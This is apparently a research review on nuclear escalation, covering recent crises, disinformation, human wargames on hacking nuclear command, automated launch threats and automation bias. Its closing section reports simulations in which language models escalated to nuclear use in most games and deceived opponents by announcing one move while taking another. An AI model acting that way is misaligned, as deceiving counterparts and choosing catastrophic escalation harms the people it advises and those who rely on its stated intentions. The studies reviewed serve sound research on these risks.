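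Russia had lost too little of its nuclear force to feel much pressure to use the rest. CSIS counts about 65 bombers with a strategic nuclear role, so the seven Tu-95s were about 11 per cent of them. Bombers account for only 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads, not all of which are deployed. Even if Ukraine had destroyed every bomber, Russia would still have had about 2,250 for its submarines and land-based missiles. A later CSIS analysis cites an estimate that Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. But that analysis puts the number of aircraft hit at 40, nearly twice as many as Janes identified as even possibly damaged.

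CSIS also points to a pattern in Russia's reactions, which have been mild when Ukraine used its own drones, as when it destroyed Tu-22M3s in 2023, and stronger when Russia saw Western involvement. In November 2024, after Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia, Russia launched a nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. The pattern is plausible but inexact, because Ukraine also used its own drones against the radars, and Russian officials alleged Western help after both the radar and the bomber attacks.

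Two other circumstances probably helped keep Russia's reaction mild. The bombers had been firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Russia could easily see a non-nuclear reason for the attack. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have been clearing the way for its own nuclear strike. If the United States had destroyed the same aircraft, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether a larger attack was coming. The mild reaction to Ukraine is therefore weak evidence about how Russia would react to a nuclear-armed attacker.

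### Four days of fighting between India and Pakistan

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) describes the fighting that followed as the worst direct military violence between the two countries since 1999. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs the fighting from official statements, satellite images and debris.

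| Date | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups | Apparently shot down several Indian aircraft |
| 7–9 May | Attacked air defence radars with drones | Apparently sent waves of drones into India, but denied it |
| 9–10 May | Struck at least 11 military sites, including airbases | Fired short-range ballistic missiles and larger drones at Indian bases |
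| 10 May | Agreed to a ceasefire | Agreed to a ceasefire |

India had never before used cruise missiles against Pakistan, and Pakistan had never fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India. Both sides also limited the fighting. India avoided military targets on the first day, neither side's pilots appear to have crossed the border, and the armies did not try to seize territory. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died, many of them in shelling in Kashmir.

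The most dangerous moment of the May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan was probably India's strike on the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad in the early hours of 10 May. The organisation that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons has its offices in the same military district, more than a kilometre from the base. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries. Former Indian officers told her that India had not meant to attack nuclear facilities, though one said the location was "in a sense a message" that India could strike anywhere in Pakistan. McClafferty warns that Pakistan could have seen the strike as a sign that India could destroy its nuclear command, which she considers the most significant risk of inadvertent escalation in the crisis.

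Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the strike "left us with no option but to retaliate", according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. This is rare direct testimony about how an attack near a nuclear headquarters affected a government. The retaliation he described was conventional. He may partly have been justifying it, since Pakistan had apparently fired a ballistic missile at India earlier that night.

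At 7:30 that morning, Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled. The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* calls the announcement a calculated reminder of Pakistan's nuclear capability. The Stimson Center judges there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between the two countries.

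Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, studied five crises since 2001 and found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun preparing to use nuclear weapons in any of them. India and Pakistan would each need to take several steps before they could launch, and Yusuf and Zeb regard most of what outsiders call nuclear signalling as "noise" meant to get attention, especially in Washington. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he knows the system well but also has a reason to present it as responsible.

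On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the war "none of our business", but the next day, after receiving what CNN's sources described as alarming intelligence, he telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a dramatic escalation. He made the call before the strike on Nur Khan and before any talk of a National Command Authority meeting. The Stimson Center suggests that the United States may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces. According to a newspaper report that McClafferty cites, the intelligence was about an Indian cruise missile. As long as the intelligence remains secret, the lack of public evidence of nuclear preparations is only mildly reassuring.

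The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief and foreign minister and to India's foreign minister. On the afternoon of 10 May, senior Indian and Pakistani officers agreed to a ceasefire over a military hotline. Trump took the credit, while India insisted that the two countries had arranged it themselves. The Stimson Center thinks Indian military pressure and American persuasion together led Pakistan to stop, perhaps helped by Pakistan's belief that it had already hit back. India apparently decided that the drawbacks and dangers of further strikes outweighed the benefits.

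### Confidence after a crisis that ended well

McClafferty sees the conflict as an intense case of the "stability-instability paradox", in which rivals fight more freely at lower levels because each expects nuclear weapons to prevent all-out war. She argues that both governments took larger conventional risks because they believed they could control escalation. Many Pakistani experts reject this reading and say that Pakistan's nuclear weapons are also meant to deter large conventional attacks.

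Each government also claimed that events had proved it right. India believed it had shown it could punish Pakistan without starting a nuclear war, and Pakistan believed it had shown it could match India. One of McClafferty's interviewees called this mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis, because it encourages both sides to accept more risk. Another expected the next confrontation to start at the level of violence this one had reached.

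Researchers face a similar temptation, because every such crisis they can study ended without nuclear war. They cannot tell whether the restraint of May 2025 was reliable or whether one more misunderstanding would have ended it. The leaders' private discussions, which are still secret, might help answer this.

### False reports and whom they affected

The fighting produced a large number of false reports, many of which did not require AI. RNZ (2025) describes a viral post that used video game footage, and news outlets that used film of a 2023 naval drill to report an Indian attack on the port of Karachi. One claim that the port had been destroyed received 2 million views, according to ISD's *Missiles and misinformation*.

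Some of the most convincing fakes did use AI. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) describes one such video, in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. McClafferty also mentions fabricated recordings of Indian officials apologising to Pakistan.

The rumour most directly relevant to nuclear war was that India had bombed a nuclear weapons store in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. The Indian Air Force denied it. The Stimson Center found minimal evidence for the story, which rested on social media falsehoods and ambiguous video. At least one clip came from another conflict.

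These reports reached a huge audience. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Disinformation spread to mainstream channels in what experts call deliberate ‘informational warfare’* reports that researchers examined 427 especially worrying posts on X, some with almost 10 million views, and found warnings on only 73. Khan (2025), in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, blames mainstream newsrooms as well as social media. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* quotes a statement that some Indian outlets ignored their government's corrections. In Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation's *Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026) found that disinformation made the conflict harder for ordinary people.

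There is no comparable evidence that a fake changed a leader's decision. McClafferty's interviewees said that the volume of contradictory reports made it hard to know which sources to trust, but they were experts and former officials, not the people in charge. The known influences on leaders were missile strikes, secret intelligence and telephone calls. An Indian journalist reported that a Pakistani officer contacted India on 10 May about an imminent attack on Karachi's port, the subject of many false stories. But Indian warships were manoeuvring in the region at the time, which would explain the fear even if the false stories on social media had no effect.

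False statements by governments may have mattered more. Pakistan denied sending drones into India on the first nights, so many Pakistanis saw India's response as new aggression, and some members of the elite complained privately that their government should already have hit back. Disinformation could plausibly influence leaders in this way, by creating public pressure to retaliate. Early on 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman also announced that India had fired six missiles that landed on its own territory. No evidence supports this. The Stimson Center suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing its own missiles, or may have misread signs of a real Indian attack. The second explanation would be more worrying, because it would mean that a nuclear-armed state had misjudged a missile warning during a war.

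McClafferty lists cyberattacks among the methods used in the conflict, but does not describe any effect on nuclear forces or on leaders' decisions.

### Lessons for other nuclear forces

CSIS considers the attack on Russia's bombers together with Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran's missiles. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation but only tens in the next waves. Israel said it had destroyed 120 mobile launchers, about a third of Iran's force. Israel had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and smuggling in drones. Until then, writers on hunting mobile missiles had relied heavily on the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots struggled to find Iraq's launchers.

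CSIS argues that these attacks should worry China, which relies on mobile launchers as well as silos that already appear vulnerable in CSIS's models. It reports that Chinese strategists are increasingly concerned about American non-nuclear weapons, but does not attribute that concern to these attacks. Iran's experience may be a poor guide to how China's launchers would fare. Aircraft and drones can wait over an area for a launcher to appear only if the attacker controls the air, and CSIS doubts that the United States could count on this in a war with China.

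US bombers are also poorly protected against small drones. CSIS recommends better protection for their bases. Like short-range defences for missile bases, this would not threaten China's ability to retaliate.

Pakistan responded by building more conventional weapons. In August 2025 it announced an Army Rocket Force modelled on China's. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) predicts that the new force will leave more room for conventional war as an alternative to nuclear confrontation. Pakistan would then have less need to threaten nuclear use early in a crisis. But the two countries might also fire more missiles at each other, which would create more opportunities for a strike like the one on Nur Khan.

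The effect of AI is hard to isolate in any of these cases. Russia reacted about as mildly to the bomber attack of 2025 as to the smaller ones of 2023, which suggests that the drones' guidance made little difference to its response. Cheap drones and good undercover work would have made Russia's bombers vulnerable even if people had steered every drone to its target. In South Asia, new weapons, bolder policies and deepfakes all arrived between the crises of 2019 and 2025, so comparing the two crises cannot separate their effects. India's responses to terrorism also began to grow stronger before deepfakes became convincing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that India increased the intensity and scope of these responses over three crises, beginning in 2016.

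## Wargames and survey experiments with people

Experiments can separate influences that occur together in a real crisis. Researchers present the same imaginary crisis to many people, randomly vary one detail between them, and compare their decisions. The drawback is that these decisions have no real consequences for the participants' countries.

### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to test how people behave when they can disable an enemy's nuclear command, or when an enemy can disable theirs. Over about two years, 580 people in 115 teams played the game at American universities, the US Naval War College and a nuclear weapons laboratory, in Argentina, Norway and Thailand, and online. About 71 per cent were American. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16 per cent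 described themselves as nuclear experts.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", with one player as head of state and the others as ministers and advisers. The rival, "Other State", had similar conventional and nuclear forces. In the milder of two scenarios, Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed border region, declares that it now rules there and says it will defend its territory by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the other, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams chose from 16 possible actions in each scenario and wrote a plan. The players then explained their reasons individually in a survey.

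Schneider and colleagues randomly gave each team a cyber exploit against Other State's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a vulnerability in its own NC3, both or neither. The exploit had a "high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Nobody knew how long the access would last, either. The description of the vulnerability used almost the same words, with the roles reversed.

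| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert (milder scenario) | Used the exploit (milder scenario) | Used the exploit (invasion) | Used nuclear weapons (invasion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about half as many | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | had none | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | had none | 0% |

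No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the invasion scenario, 81 per cent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert, including almost 90 per cent of those with an exploit. Nine per cent of all teams used nuclear weapons, and all of these teams had an exploit.

Most teams showed restraint in both scenarios. In the milder one, they relied mainly on diplomacy and sanctions. After the invasion, most ordered air and naval attacks, but only 37 per cent sent troops into enemy territory. One player described using nuclear weapons as "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". Another wanted to use them and reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive".

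### Overconfidence and fear

Schneider and colleagues compared three predictions. Fear of a cyberattack might push states to use nuclear weapons early, uncertainty might make them cautious, or confidence in an exploit might encourage them to attack. Teams with a vulnerability but no exploit came closest to the prediction of caution. Among their players, 60 per cent in the milder scenario and 48 per cent in the invasion said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some thought their weapons might not work. This fits Gartzke and Lindsay's suggestion that a state may compromise when it discovers its own weakness, and gives little support to the fear that such a state will rush to use its weapons before losing them.

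The teams with an exploit were bolder. In the invasion scenario, 43 teams wrote explicitly about counterforce, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on nuclear command. Nineteen combined it with other attacks on Other State's nuclear forces, such as air strikes. Only four planned such attacks without a cyberattack. Players often called the exploit less escalatory because it was covert. But the victim might see an attack on nuclear command that a player considers mild as the start of a disarming strike.

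Teams that trusted the exploit were not necessarily overconfident, since they had been told that it would probably work. The better evidence of overconfidence is that some teams planned to use capabilities they did not have. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their invasion plans anyway, and many of these plans depended on it. Many vulnerable teams planned to repair the hole in their own system, although they had been told that they did not know how. Players thus tended to believe in their own cyber weapons more readily than in the enemy's.

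A vulnerability in their own NC3 also did little to deter teams from using an exploit once the crisis became serious. In the milder scenario, teams with both a vulnerability and an exploit were about half as likely to attack Other State's NC3 as teams with only an exploit. During the invasion they were slightly more likely to, and some said they had to act because their own system might already be compromised. This is discouraging for proposals to ban such attacks, because a state might comply in quiet times but break the ban in a serious crisis.

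Vulnerability led some teams to give launch authority to lower commanders or to machines, to make sure the country could still retaliate. In the milder scenario, before any invasion, one team with both an exploit and a vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to inform Other State of this. Another team proposed to announce that all its nuclear sites could launch on their own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. These teams wanted to deter an attack, but under the first team's orders a computer fault that looked like hacking could start a nuclear war.

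The evidence on predelegation and automation consists mainly of written plans and players' explanations, so it shows that people find these responses attractive but not how common they would be. The players reached these ideas through ordinary discussion in a game of about three hours, so governments with months to worry about a vulnerable network could reach them too, though they would also have time to hear objections.

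### Small groups, a strong exploit and no opponent

The 580 players made decisions in teams, so the sample size is 115. If the teams were divided evenly, each of the four groups had about 29, and the nuclear use rates of 21 and 11 per cent would represent about six teams and three teams.

A rough calculation on that assumption gives a chance of about 0.14 per cent that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would have had an exploit if exploits made no difference to their decision. The link between exploits and nuclear use is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between six teams and three is much less informative, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, almost half the time. The difference in alerts in the milder scenario could also easily be due to chance.

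Schneider and colleagues made the exploit stronger than a real one is likely to be. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how states behave, and they wanted to know whether an extremely effective one would. They acknowledge that such an exploit is unlikely to exist unless the target has a highly centralised network with few backups. Acton's "pause button", which might delay a launch without reliably preventing it, would be less tempting to use. The game therefore shows how people might act if they believed they had an excellent exploit, whether or not they were right. Schneider and colleagues recommend that states build networks with more nodes and pathways, which would give attackers less reason to believe this.

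The teams also played without a live opponent to respond to their moves, and Schneider and colleagues told players that their choices in the milder scenario would not affect the invasion. This made the teams easy to compare, but the game could not produce the spiral that Schelling described, in which each side reacts to the other's fear. Many teams did think beyond a single move, writing plans for what they would do if Other State took a certain step.

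For the same reason, the game leaves out the moment that worries Acton most. Vulnerable teams read that Other State could attack their NC3, but they never saw it fail. A wargame probably also creates confidence more easily than fear, because players can believe they have a powerful weapon after reading a card, but are unlikely to feel that a city is about to be destroyed. The finding that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear may partly reflect this difference, and it does not show that a frightened government would be safe.

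### When a survey and a wargame disagree

Another experiment shows how much the choice of method can matter. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, studied "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as those with a small explosion or an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics. Some strategists think these weapons strengthen deterrence because a threat to use them is more believable, while others fear leaders will be more willing to use them. The experiment, which was not about AI, tested the same question in a survey and in an online wargame called SIGNAL.

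In SIGNAL, three players run imaginary countries on a map, two of them with nuclear weapons. Over five rounds, they compete to build towns and bases, gather resources and hold territory. Before acting, players use tokens and face-down cards to hint at what they might do, and they can bluff. The nuclear players had only large weapons in 209 games, and had tailored ones as well in another 216. The players included recruits from a university laboratory and an online marketplace for paid tasks.

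In the survey, respondents advised a leader about a rival's planned military base, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. Tailored weapons made them significantly more likely to recommend nuclear use. In the wargame, the same weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by only 2 per cent, well within the range of chance.

Tailored weapons may still have an effect, because the uncertainty around the 2 per cent figure includes both a fall in the odds of about a third and a rise of more than half. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, in which players could attack without fear of later retaliation, the estimate rose to 24 per cent but was still not statistically significant.

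The results may differ because SIGNAL's players faced opponents who could hit back, and because they spent longer on the problem than people answering a survey. The survey may also have exaggerated the effect by giving respondents with tailored weapons three kinds of nuclear attack to choose from and the others only one. Even people choosing carelessly would pick a nuclear option more often from the longer list.

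The games themselves differed even more. Reddie and Goldblum's results imply that someone used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of the SIGNAL games without tailored weapons, compared with 9 per cent of teams in the invasion scenario of the cyber wargame. SIGNAL rewarded players for outscoring the others, and they lost little by destroying part of a coloured map. In the cyber wargame, people discussed a fictional but realistic country with colleagues and had to explain themselves in writing. Neither percentage estimates how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons.

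### Threats that a computer would carry out

Some vulnerable teams in the cyber wargame hoped that automation would deter their enemy. A government might also automate nuclear weapons to get something it wants. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, start from the old problem that a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. In the game of chicken, a driver can make such a threat believable by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve. A computer programmed to launch might have a similar effect, because it would launch regardless of the consequences.

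Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Each described a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

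| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO acted | Support for military action despite the threat | Belief that Russia might launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public (September 2023) | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | More than 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public (February 2024) | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
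| 117 members of Parliament (October 2024) | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

In the 2023 survey, 20 per cent of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed military action, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one, but between 42 and 47 per cent supported action in each version. For the 2024 survey of the public, Schwartz and Horowitz made the wording milder by removing a sentence that said a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed it because that sentence might have made the first result too easy to obtain.

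The results for members of Parliament are the most relevant and the hardest to explain. Automation made them less willing to act, but it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely if NATO acted. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The politicians may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment set out to test a different mechanism. Each politician also read both versions of the threat, which makes a small sample more informative but the difference between the versions hard to miss.

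*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an August 2026 article for a wider audience, warns that governments may be tempted to automate nuclear weapons for offensive purposes. Such a system would protect a conquest by making it too dangerous for others to help the victim, whereas Perimeter was meant for retaliation. The article says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This is a fair summary of the 2023 survey, but it simplifies the three results taken together. Only the public found the threats more credible, and the 2024 survey found no clear effect on willingness to back down.

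### The temptation and the risk of accident

Automating nuclear launch is tempting because a leader would gain from the threat at once, while an accident might never happen. A simple calculation with invented numbers suggests that automation would still do the leader more harm than good. Suppose a leader values making an opponent back down at 1 and nuclear war at −10, which is very mild. Suppose also that automation makes the opponent nine percentage points more likely to back down, a generous reading of the result for members of Parliament. The leader's expected gain is 0.09. If the warning system gives one false alarm per 1,000 days and the computer launches every time, a ten-day crisis carries about a 1 per cent chance of an accidental launch. That is an expected loss of 0.1, which already exceeds the gain. If the leader values nuclear war at −1,000, the expected loss is 10.

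The true risk of an accident would probably be higher, because the system in the experiment responds to strike aircraft as well as missiles, and NATO aircraft would be flying constantly in a crisis over Estonia. An opponent might also refuse to back down, as many respondents would have preferred, and the system would then start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

A leader might still make this choice. Someone who trusts the software too much will put the chance of an accident far below 1 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz also point out that the opponent's fear of an accident may help the leader by giving the opponent another reason to back down. The leader's safest course would be to claim that the machine is on while secretly leaving it off, but the opponent might doubt the claim. The experiments removed that doubt by having intelligence agencies confirm the order. Real agencies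 might be able to confirm that Russia had built such a system without knowing whether anyone had switched it on. The measured effects therefore probably overstate what a leader could expect to gain.

The experiments also measured only how people in a threatened country respond, so they don't directly show whether Russian leaders would want such a system. Leaders who value personal control may dislike handing it to a computer, regardless of what the British Parliament thinks.

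### Taking advice from a machine

AI is more likely to advise officers than to launch weapons for them, so it matters how people treat its advice. People can trust it too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). In 2003, errors by the Patriot air defence missiles' automated identification system, and by the people who relied on it, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

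Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst. They could keep or change their answer. Some read that their adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still under way.

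People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners learn enough to be impressed before they learn about the limits. People who had done well in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often. These figures measure how much people relied on AI, and changing an answer was sometimes right.

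Future officers may follow wrong AI advice less often than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as sex, age and practice scores, the predicted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

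The cadets also paid more attention than the public to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was not, and whether it was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain these results. The experiment cannot confirm this because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The two groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets three years later.

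According to the study, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, so the cadets' training seems not to have made them more willing to accept good advice. The 45 per cent figure may be too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, and they report 516 such trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets completed five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of all rounds, which comes to about 519 trials with advice, including any in which the AI agreed. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If so, some of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer.

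Neither experiment reproduces the conditions in which automation bias would be most dangerous for nuclear warning. Their AI was wrong about half the time, and the participants had no history with it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A nuclear warning officer might use a system for years without seeing it fail. Participants also worked alone on a brief task, while several people handle a missile warning and can question each other. The low error rate among cadets is encouraging for routine target identification, but it is weak evidence about how people would respond to a rare false alarm from a trusted system.

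### Wargames with AI advisers

The natural next step is to combine the two kinds of experiment, giving some teams in a simulated nuclear crisis an AI adviser and others none. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues that governments and foundations should pay for many such games. He is less worried about fully autonomous weapons than about gradual changes in what leaders see, how confident they feel and how long they have to decide. Surveys are a poor way to study these changes, because their effects may build up over several moves.

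Rautenbach cites as related work a recent tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, on the risks of adding AI to nuclear command. He notes that it was not an experimental wargame. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through a scenario together, which can reveal dangers the organisers had not considered. Without a comparison group, however, the exercise cannot show that AI advice changed anyone's decision.

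A useful experiment would need to measure more than how often teams used nuclear weapons. The organisers could plant an error in the AI's assessment and record whether anyone found it, how long that took and whether players who could see the original data did better. They could also let the AI be right for several rounds before it failed. This would test whether the AI's good performance makes people less careful, a question the aircraft experiments leave open.

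### What players can reveal about leaders

Few presidents have time to play wargames for researchers, so the value of these studies depends on how closely the players resemble presidents. In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider said that cyber experts and nuclear experts had played her crises very similarly. The cyber experts differed in details, such as calling up reserves to protect networks at home.

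Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review with similar findings. It compared 162 pairs of experiments on the public and on elites, and found that the two groups generally responded to changes in a scenario in similar ways. But other studies have found that the groups differ fairly widely in their overall willingness to support nuclear use. Experiments on the public are therefore a better guide to whether a factor raises or lowers support among elites than to how high that support is. This does not always hold, since automation made nuclear threats more credible to the British public but not to British politicians.

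Wargames hold people's attention better than surveys do. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same cyber scenario to wargame players and survey respondents, 97.5 per cent of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73 per cent of the respondents. But people can understand a scenario without believing it. Real leaders also have procedures, lawyers and years of intelligence about the particular people they face, which are missing from a scenario set in an invented country.

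The structure of a real government may matter as much as the people in it. In the cyber wargame, a group could overrule one player who wanted to use nuclear weapons. North Korea's nuclear law gives the decision to use them to Kim Jong Un alone, and ministers who might argue freely in a game may be afraid to contradict him. Groups can also talk themselves into taking risks, so a team is not always more cautious than an individual.

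Surveys of ordinary people can matter more directly, because leaders may pay attention to them. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It also influenced whether they thought their national leaders would order a strike. The enemy in the experiment could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and fear of retaliation might matter far more than public opinion in a crisis between nuclear-armed states.

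## Simulated crises played by language models

Wargames with people are slow and expensive, so researchers can rarely repeat them often enough to detect small effects. A language model can play the same crisis thousands of times. Several researchers have therefore used models as players, partly to learn what advice a model might give officials in a crisis. Their results range from almost no nuclear use to nuclear use in nearly every game.

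### The first experiments

The first studies are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones they tested. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models play eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and that nuclear attacks were rare. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

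*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive a model was depended partly on whether the researchers asked it directly for a team's decisions or had it simulate the players' discussion first. The models did not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

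### Payne's tournament

The best-known study of newer models is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair met six times, and each model played itself once. The models led two imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with stronger conventional forces.

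On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw a description of each option but not its numerical rank.

Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of a nuclear warning or above, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

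At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and reached the level of a nuclear threat against cities in 76 per cent. The table shows how often each model crossed these thresholds in its 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | Full strategic nuclear war |
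|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both through the accident rule |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in only one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold all eight times and won six. On the last turn of one of these games, it was losing a contest for mineral deposits. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and ordered a limited nuclear strike.

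Payne suggests that RLHF trained GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but only up to a point. Even its most extreme choices stopped short of full nuclear war, and it described one set of strikes as limited to military targets. This explanation is consistent with the 2024 study, in which the version of GPT-4 without RLHF was aggressive. Payne cannot confirm it because outsiders do not know how OpenAI trained GPT-5.2.

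Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side reduced its own level of escalation only 25 per cent of the time.

The models also deceived each other. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but most of its more serious actions went further than it had announced. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models' skill at deception had surprised him. The game invited deception by having the models choose an announcement and an action separately, but nobody told them to make the two differ.

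### Rules that rewarded escalation

The scoring helps explain why no model made a concession. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that offered a concession would therefore usually lose territory. The scoring did not reward keeping the peace or penalize the winner for the millions of deaths in a nuclear war.

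Two scenarios also gave the leaders reasons to escalate. In one, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". In the other, defeat would destroy the regime, so all options had to be considered. Both scenarios also had deadlines, so the games cannot show how much of GPT-5.2's change came from the deadline and how much from the greater danger. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the two.

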